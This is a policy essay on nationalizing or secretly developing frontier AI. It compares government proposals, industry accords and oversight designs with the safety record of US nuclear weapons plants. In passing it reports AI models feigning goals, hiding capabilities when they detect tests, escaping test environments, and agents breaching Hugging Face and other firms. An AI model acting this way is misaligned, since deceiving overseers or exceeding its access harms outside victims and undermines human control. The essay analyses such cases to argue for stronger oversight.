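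The threat of Chinese theft is real, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how far it has gone. Aschenbrenner cited the arrest of a Chinese national accused of stealing AI code from Google, which is good evidence that theft happens but weak evidence that China already has all the labs' secrets. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the government might secure such a programme, claimed that all the frontier labs were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said much the same in a passage Aschenbrenner quoted, but called it his own assumption.

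AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) described what serious protection would involve, using a five-level scale from RAND, a research organization that often works for the government. The top level is meant to withstand spy agencies that can put more than a thousand people on a target for years. Computers holding the weights would have no connection to the outside world, and the project would have to check its hardware for hidden flaws. Staff would undergo background checks, which can take years, and then continuous monitoring. By one measure, nearly half of the best AI researchers are originally from China, so many of the people such a project wanted might never get a clearance. Others might not want to join. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, thought engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would go to a startup instead.

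Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, thought this picture was too extreme. Most people at a lab do not need to read the weights of its best model, so only small groups would have to work under the strictest rules. Protecting a model after release is harder. Competitors can train their own model to imitate its answers, a technique called distillation, and Nevo knew of no reliable way to connect a model to the internet without giving attackers a chance to extract something valuable. A government that wanted complete protection would probably have to keep its best models away from the public.

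This is a strong argument for protecting weights and training methods, but a much weaker one for hiding a finding that a model deceived its testers, since that finding usually wouldn't help anyone build a copy of the model.

### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a similar idea its leading recommendation. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The government would give AI, cloud and data centre companies multiyear contracts, and the Pentagon would give their supplies top priority. Companies would still build the systems. The recommendation did not specify who would judge safety or which information would be secret.

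Congress has not set up the programme, but the commission gave the comparison with the Manhattan Project official standing, and later writers on both sides cite it. A year later President Trump made the same comparison when he launched DOE's Genesis Mission, but that programme uses AI for scientific research and does not aim to build AGI.

### A centralized project with safety rules

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, interviewed experts about a question the commission had left out, which was how to make such a project less dangerous. She assumed that the government had already put all AGI development into one project under its direct control, and took no position on whether it should.

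Her project has more internal checks than Aschenbrenner's. Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever they increased effective computing power by a set amount or a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings would travel through something like CRITIC, a government system from 1959 for sending critical intelligence to the President. According to a declassified CIA report, that system cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year.

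Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could use a dissent channel, where someone else would argue their case to keep them anonymous. The channel would have to resolve disputes as well as record them. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, the project could continue only after its staff had made a positive case that the next stage was safe.

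The most important check would be a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has no such power over the weapons sites. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe, so that the people managing the risks would not be evaluating their own work.

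These checks would operate almost entirely inside the project. Reports of dangerous abilities would go to the board, selected officials in the executive branch, the internal auditors and the risk team. Hastings-Woodhouse wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, but an employee who gave classified information to the public would still face prosecution. The public would have to trust that the board was independent and that project leaders told it the truth.

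### Legal routes to state control

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President a way to control what an AI company builds while its shareholders keep ownership. As Hastings-Woodhouse explains, the government can compel companies to accept contracts that it considers necessary for national defence. It can also direct scarce materials, services and facilities to that work. The government could therefore assign most of the chips and data centres suitable for training frontier models to its own project. Other companies would still be legally free to train a rival model, but they would lack the enormous amount of computing power required.

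She notes that lawyers disagree about whether the President could do this, especially without Congress or the courts. The best-known cautionary precedent is the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. That case concerned seizure, so it does not settle how far the government can go in compelling companies to accept contracts.

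Two administrations have turned to the Defense Production Act in dealing with AI companies. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers of very large models to report their safety tests, a requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025. In early 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could use it against Anthropic, a leading AI lab, in a dispute over the company's limits on military uses of its models.

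Export controls give the government another way to restrict frontier AI. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), an article on a partisan website, describes a Commerce Department directive of 12 June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. The company could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. It said it had received about 90 minutes' warning and no specific reasons. If this account is right, the government took two models off the market in an afternoon without nationalizing the company or classifying its work.

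Classifying AI research is legally harder because ordinary classification covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that others produce for it. Congress has not passed an equivalent of Restricted Data for AI, so a private lab's own discoveries are generally outside the system. Work done under a government contract can be classified, so a compulsory contract could bring a lab under state direction and its research under secrecy rules at the same time.

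### DOE as tester and builder

On 29 September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would give DOE 90 days to set up a testing programme for AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Their developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Anyone who refused, or who released a system without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day.

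The bill tells DOE to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seems likely to arise. DOE would only propose these options and would need another law to carry out most of them. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill bans the release of untested systems, but no clause requires a system to pass the tests. A developer has to participate and supply what DOE asks for, but could apparently release a model immediately after a very poor report. The sponsors seem to have wanted evidence before setting rules, since DOE would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which might include licences.

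DOE would offer "standardized and classified" tests and, where feasible, classified assessments by independent third parties. Developers would get a formal report on their own systems, and Congress would get DOE's recommendations, with updates every year. The bill does not require DOE to publish any test results. It presents blind evaluations and outside assessors as ways to "maintain transparency", but that transparency would extend only to people with clearances.

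The bill was referred to a committee on the day it was introduced, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed that as the latest action in mid-2026. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order directs the Department of Energy (DOE) to build a platform that combines its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models, for research in fields such as energy, materials and biotechnology. The Energy Secretary runs the work, under the general leadership of the President's science adviser. Companies and universities can join as partners, subject to vetting and security rules, including classification where it applies. The order does not nationalize any company or create an outside body to judge the safety of what DOE builds.

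If Congress revived the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, DOE would test models from companies that are also its partners in the Genesis Mission. Neither the bill nor the executive order that created the mission addresses this conflict of interest.

### Arguments for public ownership

The bluntest demand for nationalization comes from the left. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, a column of 30 October, the national security journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few very rich men. He doesn't claim to know whether the labs' warnings about human extinction are sincere or a sales pitch. He objects that the public can't look inside the labs to find out.

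Many readers thought that he was proposing a bailout, so three days later he published a longer version, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*. He wrote that the owners should receive nothing, unlike the French shareholders whom the state paid generously in the 1980s. He proposed using the Defense Production Act to do this. His proposal is hard to reconcile with the law, because the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property. The original Act let the President requisition some property, but only with payment, and Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

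Using the Act could also work against Ackerman's aims. He objects that AI companies are becoming embedded in the national security state, but the President can use the Act only in the name of national defence. A takeover on that basis could easily put the companies under the Pentagon and make it harder for the public to see what they do.

Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, reached a similar conclusion from arms control. He wrote *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* in July 2026, the week Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked outside companies' systems. He asks why governments do not control AI as they control nuclear weapons if the labs' leaders believe, as they say, that it could become as dangerous. He does not expect any company or country to stop voluntarily, because each fears that a less careful rival will overtake it.

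Daalder wants global regulation and government ownership, though he admits that he has no tidy plan. He suggests that the European Union might buy Anthropic, because he trusts its commitment to safety rules. The price alone makes this unlikely. He mentions estimates that a public sale of the company's shares could raise a trillion dollars or more, several times the EU's annual budget. The US government also reviews foreign purchases of American companies on security grounds, and would probably block this one.

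Government ownership might not change who runs a lab. If the state hired operating contractors, as it did for the weapons plants, the same managers might stay on for a fee. One of Daalder's readers replied that nuclear control depends on rare materials and large, visible plants, whereas people can copy a model. Daalder partly concedes this when he writes that the barriers to building advanced AI are falling every month.

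Other ideas would give the public a smaller stake. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes proposals to spread AI profits through publicly held shares without votes, which would bring in money but no control. He also mentions golden shares, which would bring in little or no money but would let a government veto decisions that threatened public safety. The veto would help only if the government learned of a dangerous decision in time. Kim's model is the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal company that has produced electricity since the 1930s. That example suggests that a government could own computing centres and power supplies while private companies continued to build the AI models.

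Public stakes also have supporters on the right. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) attacked Republicans in July for backing federal ownership of private companies after years of calling Democrats socialists. In June, the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed both government ownership and central management. The institute, a free-market think tank, points out that every major communications technology has prompted calls for political control in the name of safety or jobs. That history is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

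### Regulation without ownership

Several politicians want the government to have strong powers over AI companies without owning them. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Companies would have to suspend advanced AI work until regulators had set safety requirements, and superintelligence would be banned permanently. The government could break up a company that disobeyed, and its executives could spend decades in prison. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027. The bill would leave the labs private, but in practice it would restrict them more than many forms of nationalization would.

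Freedom Bunker describes several other plans. Before the November elections, Republican and Democratic senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, with a right of appeal to federal court. In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed letting the Homeland Security Secretary order an AI product shut down. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency that could inspect labs and order a pause.

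The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's main omission is a power to block the release of a model. That power would make the official who used it very influential. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March 2026, predicts that regulators who approve models will use the power to suppress opinions they dislike. A right of appeal would reduce that danger, as long as judges and the public could see the reasons for a refusal. An appeal would be much harder to win if the evidence were classified.

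### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The name comes from an order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and does not mean that the government is building superintelligence. The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* quotes Trump describing its task as "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep the United States ahead.

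The Super Intelligence Force is a policy body, and creating it did not nationalize the AI industry. Companies continue to build the models and own the results, and the announcement gave the force no power to classify their research or license their products. But because an intelligence chief leads it, the force may treat AI mainly as a security matter. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

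The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to recommend what the federal government should do. It is also reviewing how companies report hacks and other incidents, and what the government could do about them under existing law. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported on 16 October that the force had begun work and had told the labs to report incidents. The Justice Department has since announced its own task force to coordinate investigations involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* says this task force will be the department's main contact with Clayton's force.

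The report is due in the first half of February 2027, with the exact date depending on when the period for writing it began. It had not appeared by early December. On 3 December, officials from the force met AI companies to set deadlines under a voluntary safety accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Who would build and who would check

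The table compares the plans that describe an institution in some detail.

| Plan | Who builds | Who holds the secrets | Who judges safety | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner's Project | Merged labs working with the government | Vetted researchers and security agencies | The project's own leaders | Very little at first |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's project | One government project | The project | A board with binding powers | Little, unless the board or Congress speaks out |
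| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Private companies | The companies and DOE | DOE tests, but cannot fail a model | DOE's advice to Congress, but not necessarily the test results |
| Genesis Mission | DOE and its partners | DOE and its partners | DOE | Research that security rules allow DOE to release |
| Super Intelligence Force | Private companies | The companies | Mainly the companies and auditors they hire | Whatever the companies and the government choose to publish |

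Only the second plan has a body outside management, its board, that could stop a model on safety grounds. Under every plan, outsiders would learn what had gone wrong only if someone with inside access chose to tell them.

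## What the nuclear record implies for secret or state-run AI

People who cite the weapons plants as a warning about AI usually leave out some of the steps. In full, the argument is:

1. For decades the US nuclear weapons complex worked in secret and policed its own safety, and it contaminated its surroundings and endangered people.
2. Secrecy and self-regulation caused much of this or made it last longer.
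3. A secret or state-run AI project would work under the same conditions.
4. Those conditions would have similar effects on AI.
5. The resulting harm would be greater than the harm that secrecy prevents, mainly by making theft harder.

If all of this is true, the United States should not build frontier AI in such a project.

What happened at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Rocky Flats is well established, but the history supports only a modest claim about causes, that self-regulation and production pressure started most of the failures and secrecy prolonged them. A stronger claim about secrecy would have to account for the Navy's reactors, which also operated under secrecy but had a good safety record.

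An AI project's design determines whether it would operate under the same conditions as the nuclear weapons complex. Aschenbrenner's Project would, because its own leaders would judge its safety and the public would see very little. A state-owned lab that published its safety tests and answered to an outside regulator would avoid those conditions. The argument therefore counts against secret projects that regulate themselves, but not against state ownership alone. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how closely AI resembles plutonium and whether theft is the greater danger.

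### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history. These scholars disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace studied Leo Szilard's efforts to get physicists to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed, and found limited or ambiguous success at best. Toby Ord pointed to the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project and argued that an AI project with security as good as that of Los Alamos would still leak its key ideas and that rivals would stay close behind. A project that put off safety work until just before it had powerful AI would then have almost no time for it. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe thought that secrecy could badly damage an organization's deliberations and the trust needed to cooperate with others.

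Ord's argument is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants secrecy to protect the project's lead so that it has time to work on safety. But secrecy can still delay rivals even if some secrets leak. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two on its first bomb. Had the Americans published everything, the Soviets would presumably have saved more time.

The works on domestic safety rules that Hatz reviews mostly draw on civilian nuclear power and other industries with an outside regulator. The weapons plants had no outside regulator for most of their history, so they are a closer match for a state-run AI project, but researchers seem to have made little use of them.

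Critics often object that AI and nuclear technology are too different to compare. Hatz replies that a precedent can serve as a warning without being a template, and that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. That seems right, but the warning rests on a single case, which limits how much it can show. Zaidi and Dafoe raise this problem about their own work, and Ord notes that nobody can rerun history with one thing changed.

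The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons is more critical of the comparison. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (War on the Rocks, 2026), she argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One of her examples is Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She wants to give the government time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, whereas a wartime crash programme is meant to speed up development.

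However, two comparisons in Gibbons's article favour more government control of AI, although neither requires the government to work in secret. The President alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a dangerous model. But voters choose the President, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order, whereas a chief executive answers to investors. The second comparison concerns "surety", the Pentagon's word for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. The military guards its weapons closely, while AI companies make money by spreading their models as widely as they can.

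Gibbons also recalls that Albert Einstein's biggest regret was signing the August 1939 letter, written by Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be building an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable at the time, but in 1942 Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme. American investigators found strong evidence of this in Strasbourg in late 1944, but few of the people building the American bomb knew about it. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project after learning that the Germans had given up.

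Secrecy also creates a problem unrelated to contamination. If a project exists because of a race, it is important to know whether the race is real, but in a secret project the people with the evidence also have jobs and budgets that depend on the answer. Outsiders could not check an intelligence report about how close China was to AGI.

### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most direct argument against secret development in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He objects to developing AGI in secret whether a company or the government is in charge. He published the piece in April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group he founded.

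He guessed that a new capability typically existed inside a lab for three to nine months before the company announced it. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen this gap. They would fear a public backlash, competitors and regulators, and they could use the new system to automate their research, so fewer people would need to know about it.

A few dozen people would then be responsible for working out whether the system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, staff suspect that a system is only pretending to have the goals they tried to give it. In another, they know of a redesign that would probably let them monitor its thoughts, but it would take time and money and make the system less powerful. Hanford's managers faced a similar choice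 in 1945. They could have let the fuel cool for longer, but that would have delayed the plutonium.

Kokotajlo also explains why a company might tell the President about its project early. A President who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew about it and was helping to protect it from China would be more likely to regard the whistleblower as a traitor. A President already involved would also hesitate to consult outside experts, since any of them could leak.

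The nuclear record supports much of this. At Savannah River, reports of reactor incidents could stop at the office also responsible for production. At Oak Ridge, compartmentalization kept the people handling uranium from learning that it could start a chain reaction. But small secret groups are sometimes right. Kokotajlo mentions the Manhattan Project physicists who correctly calculated that the first atomic test would not set fire to the atmosphere. In 1954 another small group of weapon designers expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. It is unclear whether more reviewers would have caught the mistake.

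Kokotajlo goes further and predicts that the most likely result is an untrustworthy superhuman system run by people who trust it. We cannot judge from the weapons plants whether he is right, because that depends on how hard such systems are to control.

He proposes that labs keep their weights private but report what their best internal models can do, publish the evidence for thinking them safe, and let employees criticize that evidence in public without needing approval. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model in internal use. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the safety case.

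Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race as hard as they can anyway, and expects the Chinese government to find out what the labs are doing whether or not the American public does. He points out that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from Stalin. This is broadly true. A few congressional leaders heard about the project in 1944, without technical details, while Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb. But American labs probably know less about one another than Chinese intelligence knows about them, so publication could help rival American labs more than it would help China.

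Kokotajlo admits that the same small group would still make the decisions. This matters because managers at the weapons plants often knew about a danger and did nothing. Outside criticism worked at Savannah River in 1987, when DOE cut the reactors' power during a review. But DOE had commissioned that review and could hardly ignore it, whereas a lab could ignore thousands of critics unless somebody had the power to demand an answer.

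### If somebody steals the model

Supporters of secrecy can reply that a stolen model could do more harm than a hidden accident. Hanford's iodine mostly affected a few counties, whereas a hostile government with a copy of the best American model could use it anywhere, without the original safeguards. Kokotajlo himself said it was "quite plausible" that China would steal an American lab's weights when the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez asked him about it.

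Suppose this is right, and theft would do more harm. It still doesn't follow that the project should keep everything secret, because we also need to know how much secrecy changes the odds. Keeping a piece of information secret is worthwhile only if

Secrecy makes an AI project safer if it reduces the expected harm from theft or misuse by more than it increases the expected harm from dangerous flaws going uncorrected. Expected harm here is the chance of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause.

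Nobody has reliable numbers for the security benefit of secrecy or the harm it does by limiting outside review, but their rough sizes vary with the kind of information. Keeping weights secret has a large security benefit. It does less harm, because outsiders can test a model through a monitored connection without holding a copy, although such a connection has its own security risks. Training methods are a harder case because they are valuable to a rival, but reviewers may need to know how a model was trained to judge whether it is safe. Concealing a finding that a model deceived its testers usually has almost no security benefit and could do great harm.

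Some safety findings would help an attacker, such as a detailed account of how to make a model give instructions for a biological weapon. A lab could announce that it had found such a problem and tell only people with security clearances how to reproduce it. Similarly, the AEC could have disclosed the contamination of fish in the Columbia River while keeping the sensitive details secret.

A foreign government that stole an American model would also get its flaws. If the American project knew that the model was untrustworthy and kept quiet, the foreign government might use it without knowing this, and a resulting accident could harm Americans too.

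A secrecy law for AI would have to treat these kinds of information differently. Congress made no such distinction when it defined Restricted Data.

### Evidence outside the fence

Edward Martell could check the AEC's assurances about Rocky Flats because plutonium had left the site and stayed in the soil. A flaw in a model that a lab uses only internally may leave nothing for outsiders to find, and they may not even know the model exists.

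Insiders at a secret AI project might also miss a model's flaws. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can sometimes tell a test from real use, which could allow them to perform badly on purpose or hide their goals. Secrecy at the weapons plants mainly delayed disclosure of what somebody already knew, but in an AI project it could also delay the discovery of problems, because fewer people would be looking. The closest nuclear parallel is probably the uranium solution at Oak Ridge, where nobody at the plant understood the danger until a visitor noticed it.

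In one way AI leaves better evidence than the nuclear complex did. Nobody can now measure the iodine Hanford released, but a lab that keeps a model's weights can run the same model years later and test it in ways nobody had thought of at the time. Investigators would also need logs of what the model had done. A law could require labs to keep both for every model they use internally, including those they never release. But this would help only after the event, and only if the lab complied.

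AI also changes much faster than a waste site. The DNFSB's recommendation on Pantex took nearly six years to resolve. If a lab keeps a new capability to itself for three to nine months, as Kokotajlo guesses, it could replace the model before a similar process was half finished. The lawsuits and document requests that opened the weapons plants to outside scrutiny would probably also be too slow.

The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (Tooze 2026) that people who are uncertain about the future turn to history and usually find a story with a reassuring ending. The history of the weapons plants could reassure people in this way, because the documents came out, Congress changed the law, and DOE began cleaning up. But this took more than forty years, and a serious AI accident might not allow that long to respond.

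The speed of AI development also favors openness, because some secrets lose their value sooner. Figures on plutonium output could have helped an enemy for decades, but much of what a lab knows about last year's model may be of little use to a rival that has caught up.

Another difference is that the government held nuclear secrets from the start, while private companies developed frontier AI. Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, a Russian summary of an essay in that magazine, adds that governments can track nuclear materials far better than the components of AI. If Washington classified frontier research now, thousands of people, some of them abroad, would already know much of it. Secrecy would therefore probably keep less from rivals than it did in 1943, while keeping the public just as ignorant of new work.

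### Who found the 2026 incidents

These arguments against a secret state project would matter less if private labs were just as closed. Incidents in 2026 provide some evidence about how closed the labs are. According to Minval Politika, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported that advanced models got out of test environments and reached the internet without permission.

Disclosure of a July security breach by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) was far better than the nuclear weapons complex usually managed. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. On 26 August it published a technical report, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their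 own findings.

OpenAI had the best access to its agents' activity, but Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the problem first. OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until after Hugging Face had gone public. Hugging Face was in much the same position as Martell, because in both cases the problem had spread outside the organization responsible and reached someone who was free to talk about it.

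Disclosure was slower in a case that affected Australia. The intrusion happened in June, OpenAI learned of it in August, and it told Australia in September. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during tests dating back to April. In both cases the public had to rely on the company to find and report the problem. The delays were much shorter than those at Hanford, but these are only the incidents that became public, and all of them involved computers outside the company. An incident that stayed inside a lab would have no outside victim to report it.

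If the AI project had been state-run, Hugging Face could still have announced that somebody had broken in. But the public would probably have learned less afterwards, because the government could have classified its own findings and kept outside researchers from publishing theirs. Private control was therefore more open in 2026, mainly in how much the public could learn once an incident had affected an outsider.

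AI companies might not stay as open as they are now. Kokotajlo expects a private AGI project to be secretive by default. At Love Canal, a company with no state secrets kept quiet for decades, and AI companies have their own reasons for secrecy, including investors, lawsuits and trade secrets.

The government has already added some secrecy without taking over any company. Newsday reported that on 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal officials spend up to a month before release examining the most advanced models for national security risks, if the developer agrees. In September a group of advocates complained that the framework for these reviews was itself confidential. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), hosted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked Trump to publish it. There is good reason to keep some test results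 secret, but there seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing what the government tests for and what happens if a model does badly.

### Oversight behind the fence

Some secrecy around frontier AI is probably unavoidable, but the nuclear record suggests several ways to reduce the damage that secrecy causes. None of them requires the government to publish model weights.

Outside inspectors need security clearances and their own right of access, as the DNFSB's engineers have. An AI inspector would need to run tests on any internal model, read its logs and speak to staff without a manager in the room. The inspector would also need the power to decide what was relevant, which DOE claimed for itself in 2026 and used to refuse requests from the board. DOE never had enough engineers to challenge DuPont, and an AI inspectorate would have trouble hiring experts because the labs can pay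 them far more.

The people who build a system should not make the final decision about whether it is safe. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, extend this to the choice of how much risk is acceptable. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped invent modern risk analysis and who thought that in a democracy experts should estimate a risk and elected institutions should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed a limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers now choose their own limits and use the race with China to justify them.

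The claim that broad democratic deliberation largely set America's nuclear safety limits is too generous. It fairly describes parts of civilian nuclear regulation, but at the weapons plants the AEC set the limits and decided whether it had met them. The same paper's criticism of the AI labs still holds, and it would apply equally to a government project that set its own limits in secret.

Hastings-Woodhouse sees one advantage in a single government project, which is that it could apply the same rules to all its work. Rival labs may weaken their safeguards to keep up with one another, and Anthropic's safety policy let it do so if a less cautious developer was getting ahead. But the fear of losing to China would remain, and it could affect a government project the way the President's plutonium targets affected the AEC. Her plan therefore has a board that can stop the work, and the riskiest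 steps would need the approval of more than a simple majority of its members.

Staff who see a danger need somewhere safe to report it. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure for technical dissent as a model. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the complaint, and the employee can appeal. She would also let junior technical staff halt a training run at once, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. A longer pause would need senior approval. A saboteur could abuse this power, but a short halt would do little harm compared with a disaster.

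Current law gives such employees uncertain protection. It covers government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". That standard fits a worker who finds a leaking drum, but an AI researcher may have only a reasonable suspicion that a model is hiding something. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a proposal to protect employees who report on reasonable suspicion. In a secret project, the law would also have to name cleared people outside the project who could receive the complaint, such as inspectors and members of Congress. Otherwise an employee who complained to anyone but the boss would be committing a crime.

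Criminal liability would give managers a reason to take these reports seriously. Rockwell's managers escaped charges partly because they could say they had followed DOE's instructions. A law could instead require a named official to sign every safety report, with a prison sentence for knowingly signing a false one. Courts already have procedures for handling classified evidence. But the President supervises federal prosecutors and can issue pardons, so the threat of prosecution would be weakest in a project run from the White House.

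Secrecy about safety should also have an end date, which Restricted Data lacks. An AI law could make release the default. For example, an incident report might become public after six months unless an outside body agreed a particular passage still needed protection. The project would then have to justify each delay, as Judge Taylor required DOE to do for the waste permits at Oak Ridge. Weights and current training methods could have much later release dates or none.

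Finally, an oversight board for AI would need rules that keep its seats filled. Since the DNFSB lost its quorum, DOE has faced less oversight, so it has had little reason to want new members. If a board had to approve each major training run, the project's leaders would have a reason to want its seats filled, because the project would stop if the board could not vote. Members could also serve until their successors arrived. Nobody could then disable the board by failing to fill seats, though a President could still appoint loyalists and Congress could suspend these rules in an emergency.

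### Embedded evaluators and the Accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work within the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could do much of what the DNFSB's resident inspectors do at Hanford and Los Alamos. They could see models months before release, before outsiders could otherwise test them. But an evaluator who reports only to the company's management adds expertise, not outside oversight. The pledges are also voluntary, so a company could end the arrangement when it became inconvenient. DOE obstructed the DNFSB even though Congress had written the board's access into law, and evaluators who are in a lab by invitation would have weaker grounds to insist on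 access.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main commitments. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee read the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

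ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes Trump praising the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Self-policing is a fair description. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or require a particular testing method. The companies will develop the standards together, and each will choose its own auditor.

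Companies buy financial audits in much the same way, so the model is not absurd. But the law requires public companies to have those audits, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a separate board to inspect the auditors. No such board would inspect an AI auditor working under the Accord, and a company that disliked a report could hire another auditor the following year.

On 3 December the companies in the Accord agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. They also aim to have the board committees meet by then. These dates make it easier to see whether the companies keep their word, but the companies have not promised to publish the auditors' findings.

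### Three proposals compared

The table applies the same tests to Aschenbrenner's Project, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill on testing by DOE, and the Accord.

| Question | Aschenbrenner's Project | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | White House Accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can cleared outsiders inspect the work? | Congress might, but there are no dedicated inspectors | Yes, DOE and, where feasible, third parties | Only an auditor that the company chooses |
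| Does somebody other than the builder judge safety? | No | DOE tests the model, but cannot block its release | The auditor gives an opinion, and the company decides |
| Is there a protected channel for staff? | None proposed | None proposed | None proposed |
| Can people go to prison for hiding a danger? | No new offence | No new offence, but fines of at least $1 million a day for not taking part | No new offence |
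| Is there a date for releasing safety findings? | No | No | No |
| What protects against empty seats? | Nothing specific | There is no board, and DOE's programme expires after seven years unless Congress renews it | Nothing outside the company |

The bill would be the easiest to fix, because DOE would already have the legal power to demand models and data. Congress could add a staff channel, a deadline for publishing test summaries, and the power to block the release of a model that fails. Congress would also have to move the testing from DOE, which works with the companies in the Genesis Mission, to a body that is not their partner.

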